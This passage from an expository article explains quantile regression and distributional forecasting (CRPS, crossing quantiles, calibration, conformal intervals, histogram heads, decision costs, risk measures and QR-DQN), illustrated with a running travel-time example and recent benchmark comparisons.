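Above y, the same argument gives ∫ from F(z) to 1 of (1 − τ) dτ = (1 − F(z))²/2. Together these are half the integrand of the CRPS, so

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ ρ_τ(y − F⁻¹(τ)) dτ.

A network that minimises the summed pinball loss over an even grid of levels is therefore approximately minimising the CRPS.

The identity explains why the score rewards the true distribution: the true quantile minimises the expected pinball loss at every level, so the true distribution minimises the integral. The definition gives a sharper statement. If G is the true distribution function, the expected score at each z splits just as squared error does, and

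E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz.

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only if F matches G. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

For the trip, G is 0.6 between 20 and 60 minutes, so the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 × 40 = 9.6. The expected pinball losses of the five midpoint quantiles are 1.6, 4.8, 8, 7.2 and 2.4, which average 4.8, and twice that is also 9.6.

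| Forecast for the trip | Expected CRPS (minutes) |
|---|---|
| True distribution, or five midpoint quantiles | 9.6 |
| Four midpoint quantiles | 10.0 |
| Bell curve with the correct mean and variance | 11.7 |
| 20 minutes with certainty | 16.0 |
| 36 minutes with certainty | 19.2 |

For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so point forecasts and distributions can be compared on one scale. Forecasting the true mean gives the worst score here. The bell curve scores surprisingly well even though it peaks where no trip ends, so a decent CRPS doesn't guarantee that a forecast has the right number of peaks.

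### Crossing quantiles

The summed loss does not force the 0.7 output to stay below the 0.9 output. If the quantiles cross, they no longer describe a distribution. Straight lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. In the Engel data, the lines for τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 meet at an income of about 170 francs, lower than any household's in the data, and below that income the model predicts a 0.05-quantile above the 0.95-quantile. A network's outputs can also cross in the middle of the data, wherever the estimation error is larger than the true gap between neighbouring quantiles.

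The cheapest remedy is to sort the outputs, which is what *Toto 2.0* does when it forecasts and what *TabICLv2* does by default. Sorting always lowers the summed pinball loss. The reason is that the loss can be written as

ρ_τ(u) = τu + max(−u, 0),

and only the first part depends on the level. If the output at a lower level τ is a and the output at a higher level τ′ is a smaller number b, swapping them reduces the total by (τ′ − τ)(a − b), whatever the outcome turns out to be. With 62 minutes at level 0.7 and 58 at level 0.9, the swap saves 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. It also leaves the average of the outputs unchanged, so a model that needs only the mean can ignore crossings.

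But sorting the predicted quantiles can hide a bad fit. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) describes test scores with a ceiling, where separately fitted quantiles cross among the pupils with the highest earlier scores. It argues that frequent crossing shows the model has not captured how the distribution changes with the input, and recommends constraining the order of the quantiles during training when crossing is frequent.

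One way to prevent quantiles from crossing is to have the network output the lowest quantile and a series of non-negative gaps, which it adds up to get the others. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) also builds the order into its network, because doctors need coherent estimates of quantities such as the times by which a quarter and a half of similar patients will have died. Another option is to give the network the level τ as an input and restrict the weights so that the output never falls as τ increases. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) also lists penalties on crossing during training.

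Guaranteeing ordered quantiles through non-negative gaps can make predictions worse, though it is unclear by how much. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) compared methods on three synthetic data sets, using 100 networks per method to average out the random starting weights. The network with non-negative gaps tended to predict worse distributions than networks that output quantiles directly. A plausible reason is that an error in one gap shifts every quantile above it. Results for Airbnb prices in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* were more mixed. Non-negative gaps gave the best CRPS by a small margin but doubled the width of the 95% intervals, while sorting gave the lowest percentage error and left the width unchanged. Sorting seems a sensible default unless crossings are frequent.

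### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if outcomes behave like draws from the predicted distributions. For example, about 90% of outcomes should fall at or below the predicted 0.9-quantile. Landsgesell and colleagues describe the common check, which is to compute F(y), the predicted probability of a value at or below the actual outcome y, for each forecast and plot a histogram of the results. For a calibrated model with continuous outcomes, the histogram is flat. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, the values of F(y) pile up near 0 and 1.

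Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of a closed bridge every day is calibrated. A forecaster who has the bridge's timetable and predicts exactly 20 or exactly 60 minutes is also calibrated, and that forecast is far more useful. It is sharper, meaning that its predicted distributions are more concentrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, not on the outcomes. The usual aim is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. The CRPS combines calibration and sharpness in one number, which is 9.6 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second.

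The flat histogram also shows only that the forecasts are calibrated on average over all occasions. Suppose the bridge is closed on 70% of mornings and 10% of evenings, and trips are split evenly between the two. A forecast of 40% for every trip matches the overall closure rate but is wrong for both mornings and evenings. Calibration for each input separately is much harder to achieve and to check, because most inputs occur only once.

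### Why a 90% interval can cover less than 90%

A linear quantile fit has almost exactly the right share of its training observations below it, as the counting result for Bassett and Koenker's estimator guarantees. This guarantee doesn't extend to new data. The fit is adjusted to the training observations, including their noise, so a larger share of new observations falls outside the range between a lower and an upper fitted quantile.

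For linear models with d inputs and n observations, *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) calculates that a quantile at level α above 0.5 covers roughly

α − (α − ½) · d/n

of new outcomes, whatever the distribution of the noise. With 500 trips and 50 inputs, the fitted 0.95-quantile covers about 0.95 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 90.5% of new trips. By symmetry, about 9.5% fall below the fitted 0.05-quantile. The interval between them, nominally 90%, contains about 81%. For the Engel data, with two coefficients and 235 households, the shortfall is well under one percentage point.

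The formula comes from a simplified linear setting and does not carry over to a neural network with millions of weights. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (2025) notes that quantile regression can cover too much, but in most settings covers too little. One correction is to fit at a level above the target coverage. In the example with 50 inputs, fitting at level 0.944 should give a coverage of about 0.9.

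Conformal correction needs no formula for the bias. Romano and colleagues introduced the version for quantile regression in 2019, and Besher and colleagues describe it.

1. Train the lower and upper quantiles on one part of the data and set the rest aside.
2. For each observation set aside, record how far the outcome lies outside the interval, with a negative number if it lies inside.
3. Sort these numbers and pick the one at the required rank.
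4. Widen every future interval by that amount on both sides, or shrink it if the amount is negative.

With 99 observations set aside and a 90% target, the required rank is 90. If the new observation comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9. This holds even if the quantile model is bad, though the intervals will then be wide.

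The guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each input. Suppose the interval covers 97% of weekday trips, which make up 80% of all trips, and 62% of weekend trips. The average coverage is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 90%, so the conformal step makes no correction, and weekend travellers are still late far more often than they expect. The guarantee also requires the new data to resemble the old. Besher and colleagues report that coverage degrades when observations depend on each other over time or when the distribution changes, and they describe variants that give recent errors more weight.

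### Histogram heads

The main alternative to quantiles is a histogram head, trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the bin containing the outcome. It fixes the bins and learns their probabilities, the reverse of quantile regression. These probabilities are never negative, so the distribution function never decreases and quantiles cannot cross. Two peaks are easy to see, and the quantile at any level is the point where the accumulated probability reaches that level.

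The drawback is that someone must choose the range in advance. If the bins run from 0 to 100 minutes, a 600-minute trip falls in the last bin and counts as about 100 minutes in the mean. Quantile outputs can take any value, and Dabney and colleagues name this freedom from preset bounds as a main benefit, especially when the range of returns varies a lot between states, as it can in reinforcement learning. However, the highest quantile output gives no information about the distribution above it. Qu and colleagues extend their distributions below the 0.001-quantile and above the 0.999-quantile with exponential tails, whose shape is assumed, not learned by the network.

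Histograms and quantiles also differ in resolution. A histogram with 5-minute bins has the same resolution throughout its range but cannot distinguish 21 minutes from 24. Quantiles are closer together where outcomes are common and farther apart where they are rare, which is efficient if the common cases matter most and unhelpful if the rare ones do.

The losses also differ in how they penalise near misses. Suppose a trip takes 62 minutes and the network gave the correct bin a probability of 0.1. Cross-entropy gives the same penalty whether the other 0.9 was in the next bin or at 5 minutes, while the CRPS and the pinball loss give a much larger penalty in the second case. Given unlimited data, cross-entropy and the CRPS are both lowest for the true distribution, but Landsgesell and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same tabular models with different scores changed their performance, and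 that the results depended on which score was used for evaluation.

### Recent tests

Among tabular models, quantile and histogram outputs both now work well. Qu and colleagues chose quantiles because they beat both squared error and bins on root-mean-square error in preliminary experiments. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a competing model with a 5,000-bin histogram head and tests it on the pinball loss, which quantile models are trained to minimize.

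The test took the regression data sets from TabArena, a public benchmark of tables, and averaged the pinball loss over the levels 0.1 to 0.9. (The report counts ten levels but lists nine.) There were four competitors:

- linear quantile regression, with a separate fit for each level;
- XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, trained on all the levels together;
- a quantile random forest, which trains with squared error and reads quantiles from the outcomes that land in each leaf of its trees;
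- *TabICLv2*, with its 999 quantiles.

For each split of each data set, the best model scored 1 and the worst 0. TabPFN-3 averaged very close to 1, so it was at or near the top on almost every split. But a single bad competitor stretches this scale and can make narrow and wide leads look alike. In the significance test, which is more informative, TabPFN-3 ranked significantly ahead of every competitor except TabICLv2.

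So a histogram head can match or beat a quantile head on the quantile head's own training loss. This doesn't show that bins are better than quantiles, because the two models also differ in architecture, size and the synthetic tables they were trained on. The test also covers only levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves out the tails, where the two designs should differ most. The successor model, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranked first of 52 methods on *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores whole predicted distributions with the CRPS and similar metrics.

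*Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* tests how a language model should produce its quantiles. In the standard design, the network compresses the whole text into one vector, and 99 separate linear maps turn that vector into 99 quantiles. The alternative appends 99 special tokens to the text, one for each quantile level. Each token can draw on different parts of the text and gets its own vector, which a single shared linear map converts into the quantile for that level.

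The researchers fine-tuned language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to use an Airbnb listing's description to predict the spread of its prices over several months. The other was to predict how long answers to a Stack Overflow question take to arrive. They also gave the models eight similar listings or questions, with quantiles of their known outcomes. The table compares the two designs with these neighbours included. The CRPS skill score is the fraction by which a model improves on always predicting the overall distribution of the training data, so higher is better. The interval width is the distance between the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles as a percentage of the median.

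| Task and model size | Skill, standard | Skill, tokens | Width, standard | Width, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, 1.7 billion | 0.459 | 0.468 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| Airbnb, 4 billion | 0.470 | 0.470 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Airbnb, 8 billion | 0.480 | 0.470 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Airbnb, 14 billion | 0.475 | 0.474 | 17.5 | 4.6 |
| Stack Overflow, 4 billion | 0.300 | 0.338 | 545.5 | 274.2 |

The paper presents the token model as better on every metric, but its skill score did not improve on Airbnb. The tokens slightly lowered percentage errors and made the intervals much narrower on that dataset, but narrower intervals are better only if they still contain the outcomes, and the study does not report coverage. The gain on Stack Overflow is more convincing because the skill score rose as well. The neighbours helped more than the tokens did. Without neighbours, the standard model's skill score on Stack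 Overflow was only 0.067.

The loss comparison raises the same doubt. Each listing comes with several observed prices, so the researchers could compute sample quantiles and train on the absolute difference between those and the predictions. This approximates the Wasserstein distance, and the predictions don't all collapse to the median because each quantile level has its own target. On Airbnb, with the 4-billion model, this loss gave a skill score of 0.468 and 95% intervals with a width of about 3.6% of the median. The pinball loss on the same sample quantiles gave a score of 0.533 and a width of about 151%. The researchers call the wide intervals impractical and prefer the first loss. They may be right, since pinball training on sample quantiles is biased towards the extremes. But the wide intervals did clearly better on a proper score, which suggests that the narrow ones may be too narrow.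 Counting how many prices fell inside each set of intervals would have settled the question.

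## The view that decisions need more than the mean

People usually want forecasts to help them make decisions, and few decisions depend only on the average. This argument for predicting distributions is older than neural networks. Koenker, in the opening chapter of the textbook *Quantile Regression*, writes that the mean is "rarely a satisfactory end in itself". Gneiting lists reporting rules and tradition among the reasons people still ask for single numbers. Besher and colleagues give the examples of health authorities planning hospital capacity for bad weeks, grid operators balancing supply against uncertain demand, and flood planners concerned with rare events.

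### When the average is enough

The mean is enough if the payoff is linear in the outcome. Suppose a delivery firm makes 1,000 trips across town each month and pays its drivers 0.50 per minute. If trips average 36 minutes, the expected bill is 1,000 × 0.50 × 36 = 18,000, the same as if every trip took exactly 36 minutes.

The average is also the best single guess under any penalty of the form

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

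where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is a convex function. These are the Bregman functions, and according to Gneiting no other penalties have this property, under mild conditions. Squared error is the case φ(y) = y². It is also the only case, up to scale, that depends on the error y − x alone. Differentiating the penalty twice with respect to y leaves φ″(y), and if that depends only on y − x, it must be constant.

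So a traveller whose loss depends only on how early or late they arrive should plan for the mean only if that loss is quadratic. Arriving 20 minutes late would have to be four times as bad as arriving 10 minutes late and as bad as arriving 20 minutes early, which is rarely true in practice.

The penalties that businesses use to score forecasts often have little to do with what forecast errors cost them either. Gneiting summarises three surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error, which is the size of the error divided by the outcome. This penalty favours low forecasts. For the trip, a forecast of 20 minutes has a lower expected penalty than one of 60 until the chance of a closed bridge passes 75%, which is the wrong bias for anyone who wants to avoid being late.

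### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a traveller allows q minutes for a trip that takes Y minutes. Each minute late costs c_u, because the traveller allowed too little, and each minute early costs c_o, because the traveller allowed too much. The total cost is

c_u · max(Y − q, 0) + c_o · max(q − Y, 0).

Dividing this by c_u + c_o turns it into the pinball loss at level

τ = c_u / (c_u + c_o),

so the best allowance is the τ-quantile, and a model that minimises the pinball loss at this level also minimises the traveller's expected cost. In Koenker's example, an underestimate costs three times as much as an overestimate, so the best choice is the 75th percentile.

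If the penalty is 9 for each minute late and 1 for each minute early, the quantile level is 0.9. The table gives the penalty for three travel-time allowances.

| Minutes allowed | Cost if the bridge is open (60%) | Cost if it is closed (40%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 360 | 144 |
| 36 | 16 | 216 | 96 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 24 |

Planning for the mean costs four times as much as planning for the 0.9-quantile. Whatever a late minute and an early minute each cost, 36 minutes is never the single best plan. The average cost changes linearly between 20 and 60 minutes, so one of the two ends is always at least as good. The traveller should allow 60 minutes if a late minute costs more than 1.5 times as much as an early one, and 20 minutes if it costs less than that.

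### Ordering stock

Operations researchers know this rule from the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders a perishable product before knowing the demand. Suppose a kiosk by a ferry landing can sell 60 cakes on the 40% of days when a ferry calls and 20 on other days. A cake costs 1 and sells for 10. Each missed sale loses 9 in profit and each unsold cake loses 1, so the level is 0.9 again, and the kiosk should order 60 cakes.

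Its average profit is then 300 a day. Ordering the mean demand of 36 gives 228, and ordering 20 gives 180. If the kiosk's owner knew the ferry timetable, the average profit would be 324. The three orders fall short of that by 24, 96 and 144, which match the costs in the table above.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared forecasting models on a similar problem with food sales, where each unsold item cost 1 and each missed sale cost 5. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all along the series, had the lowest cost at 3.674 per day, 18.7% less than a naive forecast. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a series step by step, had the lowest root-mean-square error but the second-lowest cost, at 3.704 per day. Choosing the model by accuracy would therefore have raised the cost by less than 1%.

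### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Investors often care most about their worst outcomes. The 95% value at risk is the 0.95-quantile of the loss, so the loss exceeds it at most 5% of the time. The 95% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which equals the average of all the quantiles above level 0.95. The table compares three investments with the same average profit, with gains shown as negative losses.

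| Investment | Possible outcomes | Average profit | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | gain 1 for certain | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A | gain 2 (90%), lose 8 (10%) | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| B | gain 6 (90%), lose 8 (6%), lose 98 (4%) | 1 | 8 | 80 |

The worst 5% of cases for B are the 4% in which it loses 98 and another 1% in which it loses 8, for an average loss of 80. Value at risk does not distinguish A from B because it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond the quantile.

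A forecast of only the nine deciles, the quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9, would be worse still, because it would show a gain of 6 for B and 2 for A at every level and make B look like the better investment. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) warn that deciles cannot give reliable estimates of a 1% tail risk.

The pinball loss gives both risk measures. One can write it as ρ_τ(u) = max(u, 0) − (1 − τ)u. Let q be the τ-quantile of the loss Y and μ its mean. Taking the expected pinball loss at q, dividing by 1 − τ and adding μ gives

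q + E[max(Y − q, 0)] / (1 − τ).

The expected shortfall is the quantile, or value at risk, plus the average amount by which the worst outcomes exceed it. The value at risk minimises the expected pinball loss, and the expected shortfall can be calculated from that minimum loss and the mean. For the trip at level 0.9, the mean is 36 minutes and the smallest expected pinball loss is 2.4, so the expected shortfall is 36 + 2.4/0.1 = 60 minutes, the average of the slowest tenth of trips. Gneiting points out that expected shortfall alone is not the unique minimiser of any expected loss, so a model has to learn it together with something else or calculate it from its quantiles.

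Quantiles for each day do not determine the risk over several days. Suppose an asset loses 10 on 5% of days. The chance of losing 20 over two days is 5% if a loss on the first day always means a loss on the second, and 0.25% if the days are independent, even though the daily forecasts are the same in both cases.

### Two routes with the same mean

Risk-sensitive control uses these measures to choose actions. Suppose a ring road always takes 36 minutes. The bridge route also averages 36, so an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them. A traveller whose train leaves in 45 minutes should take the ring road, because the bridge route takes longer than that 40% of the time. If the train leaves in 30 minutes, the traveller might catch it by taking the bridge route but would certainly miss it on the ring road.

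A critic with five midpoint quantiles would store the returns −60, −60, −20, −20 and −20 for the bridge route and −36 five times for the ring road. Both routes average −36. The average of the two lowest values is −60 for the bridge and −36 for the ring road, so a cautious agent would take the ring road, without retraining.

Using quantiles to make cautious decisions is harder in tasks with many steps. The quantiles describe the returns of the policy the agent followed while learning them, so an agent that becomes cautious must also learn the returns of cautious behaviour. Maximising expected shortfall can also lead an agent to abandon its plan partway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

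### Quantiles in time-series forecasting

Forecasters have recently moved towards quantiles on a large scale. The shift is visible in time-series foundation models, which train on a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Perez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) found in a survey that two-thirds of these models output either a single number or a distribution of a fixed shape. *It's TIME* (2026) evaluated twelve such models, at least nine of which output the nine deciles. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) write in *t0* that most models now output quantiles, which are simpler and need less computation than drawing samples. Google's TimesFM-3 (Jain and Sen, 2026), introduced in August, also outputs nine deciles for each future step, and it ranked first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks.

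One of those benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, has 97 forecasting tasks. Its main score is twice the pinball loss at the nine deciles, divided by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Lower scores are better. Chen and Wang (2026) collected the table's results in July in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, except for the September TimesFM-3 score, which is from Meyer and colleagues.

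| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | repeats last season | 1.000 |
| Auto-ARIMA | statistical model | 0.912 |
| DeepAR | neural network that outputs a distribution | 0.853 |
| DLinear | linear network designed for point forecasts | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS | neural network designed for point forecasts | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | foundation model with quantiles | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | foundation model with quantiles | 0.490 |
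| Chronos-2 | foundation model with quantiles | 0.485 |
| TimesFM-3 | foundation model with quantiles | 0.456 |

The foundation models win by a wide margin, but they also have far more training data, so the table does not show how much of their advantage comes from predicting quantiles. The scoring may also put point forecasts at a disadvantage. According to Chen and Wang, the benchmark's designers gave neural baselines a probabilistic output where feasible and otherwise treated the point forecast as a single sample, which amounts to predicting the same number at all nine quantile levels. The archived results do not show which baselines had a probabilistic output and which were scored as a single sample.

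If outcomes follow a bell curve around the forecast, a model that repeats the exact median at all nine quantile levels scores about 29% worse than one that outputs the true deciles. N-BEATS scored 68% worse than Chronos-2. Even if N-BEATS had this full handicap, about half of the gap would remain, and it would have to come from Chronos-2's better median forecasts. DeepAR outputs a distribution and still scored worse than N-BEATS.

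The absolute error of TimesFM-3's median forecasts is one-third lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, while its pinball score is 54% lower. Its estimates of the spread therefore seem to contribute a good deal beyond the better median, although the two scores scale errors differently.

The margins over older methods may also be somewhat inflated. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) cites a count of 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. Only about 6% of those data sets had never appeared in any model's training data.

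### Quantiles in epidemic forecasting

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths as central prediction intervals at several levels, each defined by a pair of quantiles. The logarithmic score, common in earlier forecasting challenges, needs a full distribution, so *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explained how to use the weighted interval score instead.

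The score starts from an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. The interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0).

The first term penalises wide intervals, and the other two penalise intervals that miss the outcome. Suppose a hospital's 80% interval for next week's admissions runs from 60 to 150. If 100 patients arrive, the score is 90, the width of the interval. If 170 arrive, the score is 90 + 10 × 20 = 290.

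Multiplying the interval score by α/2 gives the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two endpoints. For 170 admissions the sum is 29, with 11 from the 0.1-quantile and 18 from the 0.9-quantile. The weighted interval score combines several intervals with the median. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses eleven intervals, with nominal coverage from 10% to 98%, which makes 23 quantiles including the median. The weighted interval score is then exactly twice the average pinball loss over the 23 quantiles, so it approximates the CRPS.

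An advantage for health planners is that the score splits into three parts, which show whether a model lost points because its intervals were too wide, too low or too high. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. (It also swaps two of the labels, attaching "under prediction" to outcomes that fall below the interval, where the forecast was too high.)

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* also reports the root-mean-square error of the median forecasts. The mean minimizes expected squared error, and epidemic counts usually have a long upper tail that pulls the mean above the median. A model with a perfect median can therefore have a higher root-mean-square error than one with a worse median.

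### If the cost ratio is fixed, one quantile is enough

A kiosk that always loses 9 on each missed sale and 1 on each unsold cake needs only the 0.9-quantile of each day's demand to decide how many cakes to stock. A network with a single output could learn that quantile, so this case alone does not justify predicting a whole distribution.

The 0.9-quantile is the best forecast for more than the kiosk's simple costs. It minimises many penalties besides the pinball loss, and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every one of them is a weighted mixture of simple penalties, each corresponding to a yes-or-no decision with a threshold. For example, suppose a traveller takes precautions only if the forecast exceeds 45 minutes, and the penalty is 0.9 for being unprepared for a longer trip and 0.1 for preparing needlessly. The trip has a 0.4 chance of exceeding 45 minutes, so the average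 penalty is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for a forecast of 60 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for a forecast of 36. At every other threshold, 60 does at least as well as 36, so it does at least as well under every penalty that the 0.9-quantile minimises.

The main reply is that cost ratios differ between users. Google cannot know the costs of everyone who downloads TimesFM-3, and a shop whose unsold goods keep for years will want a lower quantile than the kiosk. A small set of quantile levels can serve many users. Meyer and colleagues trained a model called t0-alpha on only five levels, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and interpolated six others. Across the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, the share of outcomes below an interpolated quantile was always within 0.011 of its level. For the trained levels, the largest error was 0.013.

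A single user's costs can also change. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) studies a newsvendor who has three chances to order, and who pays extra for late additions and a fee for cancellations. Suppose the kiosk can make one last change to its order. An extra cake now costs 2, and cancelling one refunds its price of 1 minus a fee of 0.50. Adding a cake is profitable on average if the chance of selling it is above 20%, and cancelling one is better than keeping it if that chance is below 5%. The kiosk should therefore raise its order to the 0.8-quantile of the new forecast if the order is below that, cut it to the 0.95-quantile if it is above that, and otherwise leave it unchanged. It used the 0.9-quantile for its first order, but now needs these two instead.

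For some costs, the best decision is not a fixed quantile of the distribution. Suppose missing a train costs 200, however late the traveller is, and each minute of waiting at the station costs 1. Allowing time for the 40-minute detour is worthwhile if the chance of a closed bridge is above one in six. If the detour added 80 minutes, the chance would have to be above two in seven. The right quantile level depends on the shape of the distribution, so the traveller needs to know more about the distribution than one quantile.

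Multiple quantiles also make a forecast easier to audit. Meyer and colleagues found that t0-alpha's intervals were slightly too narrow, with 78.4% of outcomes falling between its 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles instead of 80%. They found a much larger problem above the 0.9 level, where the released software returns the 0.9-quantile whatever level is requested. Only 89.3% of outcomes fell below its supposed 0.99-quantile, so a shop that stocked up to that quantile, expecting to run out one day in a hundred, would run out more than one day in ten.

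Adding exponential tails to the five quantiles, without retraining, raised that figure to 98.4% and roughly halved the pinball loss at the 0.99 level. Chronos-2, which learns the 0.01 and 0.99 levels directly, did about as well in the tails on a smaller test of twelve tasks, but only 74.4% of outcomes fell within its 80% interval. A model that publishes several quantiles is therefore not useful to everyone, and users with extreme cost ratios should check its tails first.

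### If the goal is the expected return, the mean is enough

By definition, an agent that maximises its expected return needs only the mean return of each action. If the reward already includes the cost of being late, a scalar critic can learn the average costs of 144, 96 and 24 for allowing 20, 36 and 60 minutes, and choose 60 minutes without representing the two peaks in the trip times. The distribution of trip times becomes useful when the designer does not know the costs during training or expects them to change.

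The distribution can also help an agent decide what to explore, even if the goal is to maximize expected return. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, gave QR-DQN a bonus for trying actions with a wide spread of predicted returns. A constant bonus fails in their example of ten slot machines, where the best machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 1 and the others' have 5. The agent keeps playing the worse machines because their payouts remain noisy however much it learns about them.

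They therefore reduced the bonus over time and based it only on the upper half of the quantiles. The modified agent beat ordinary QR-DQN in 12 of 14 hard Atari games. Its average gain in cumulative reward across 49 games was 483%, though a few very large improvements can dominate such an average.

But C51 used no such bonus and, like DQN, chose actions using only the mean. So the fact that many decisions need more than the mean cannot explain why C51 scored so much higher than DQN.

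## The view that learning the distribution gives a better mean

C51 chose actions using only the mean, so if learning the distribution helped, it must have improved the estimated means or the network that produced them. In *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning*, Gendron-Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) accept that in theory an agent needs only averages to make the best choice, but point out that it never observes the averages it has to predict.

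Bellemare and colleagues say that learning distributions matters "in the presence of approximation", meaning when a network estimates values for far more states than it could store separately. Rowland and colleagues make a stronger claim. They found that quantile TD learning can estimate the expected return more accurately than ordinary TD learning even with a separate entry for every state, and conclude that "to estimate the mean, it can pay to estimate the full distribution". This is compatible with the proof by Lyle and colleagues that distributional and ordinary learners often have identical means, because that proof concerns learners of the histogram type, and an average of quantiles updates differently.

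### The reasons given in 2017

Bellemare and colleagues offered five reasons for C51's success, as possibilities and not as findings.

One explanation is that distributions make steadier targets when different situations look alike to the agent, as when the timing of the reward in Pong is hidden. A scalar estimate is pulled back and forth between the possible outcomes, while a distribution can represent both. The agent's own mistakes are another source of randomness, and the blog post attributes much of C51's improvement to its ability to model them.

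Another concerns "chattering", in which a policy keeps switching between actions of nearly equal value. The ring road and the bridge route have the same mean, so small estimation errors decide which looks better, and the preferred route may change from one update to the next. The mean return from home stays at −36, but the distribution switches between a certain −36 and a mixture of −20 and −60. The Wasserstein distance between these two distributions is 19.2 minutes.

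Because of such flips, the distributional update is not a contraction when the agent also chooses the actions, meaning that it does not always bring two different estimates closer together. The means still converge. In theory, then, chattering is a disadvantage of learning distributions. Bellemare and colleagues reply that gradient descent changes the network only a little at a time, so the network learns a slowly changing blend of the competing distributions.

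The third reason is that a distribution gives the network more to predict. A distributional critic has to distinguish the ring road from the bridge route, which a scalar critic doesn't. The features its network learns for this may improve its other predictions, since all the outputs share the same earlier layers. This would explain a benefit even for an agent that uses only the mean.

The fourth is that C51's cross-entropy loss is easy to minimise. The evidence was mixed from the start, because early experiments with a similar loss on continuous densities went badly. A follow-up, *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019), concludes that C51's performance "cannot solely be attributed to a better-behaved loss function". One of its results also suggests that predicting the full distribution to get the mean could hurt.

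The last reason for this view is that learning a distribution makes it easier to build in assumptions about the task. C51, for example, treats returns above 10 as 10 and returns below −10 as −10. Clipping DQN's values in a similar way made its performance significantly worse in most games.

### QR-DQN step by step

Dabney and colleagues introduced QR-DQN a few months after C51. It learns quantiles of the return instead of a histogram and keeps almost all of DQN's network.

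1. For each available action, the network outputs N = 200 numbers, which estimate the quantiles of the return at the midpoint levels 0.0025, 0.0075 and so on up to 0.9975.
2. The agent averages the 200 numbers for each action and takes the action with the highest average, apart from occasional random moves.
3. It stores the state x, the action a, the reward r and the next state x′ in a memory, and later draws such records at random for training.
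4. For each record, an older copy of the network computes the quantiles at x′. The action a* with the highest average there supplies 200 targets, r + γθ_j(x′, a*), one for each quantile j.
5. The loss compares each of the 200 predictions θ_i(x, a) with each of the 200 targets, which makes 40,000 pairs. Prediction i uses the pinball weights for its own level, with the Huber smoothing. The loss averages over the targets and sums over the predictions.
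6. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

(The published pseudocode has the current state x in step 4 where it should have x′.)

All the pairs are necessary because the 200 quantiles at the next state stand for 200 equally likely outcomes. Each prediction needs to know what share of them it exceeds. With a separate entry for each state and no smoothing, the update is

θ_i(x) ← θ_i(x) + α · (τ_i − share of the targets below θ_i(x)).

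This is quantile TD learning. In the trip across town, suppose the agent keeps five quantile estimates at each place. The estimates at the river are already correct at −50, −50, −10, −10 and −10, and the estimates at home all start at −36. The agent drives to the river and collects a reward of −10, so the targets are −60, −60, −20, −20 and −20. Two of the five targets, a share of 0.4, are below −36. With α = 1, the estimates at home change by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 and +0.5. If the agent repeats the drive, the first two estimates keep falling until they are near −60, and the other three rise until they are near −20.

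Learning the distribution can make the mean worse for a while. The average at home started at the correct value, −36, and this update moves it to −35.9. It will drift further before it returns, because the five estimates converge at different speeds. The estimate at level 0.9 reaches its target after about 32 drives, and the one at level 0.3 after about 240.

### Why the updates settle

The predictions depend on targets that depend on other predictions, so convergence is not obvious. The argument that they do converge uses the largest gap between two quantile functions across all quantile levels and states.

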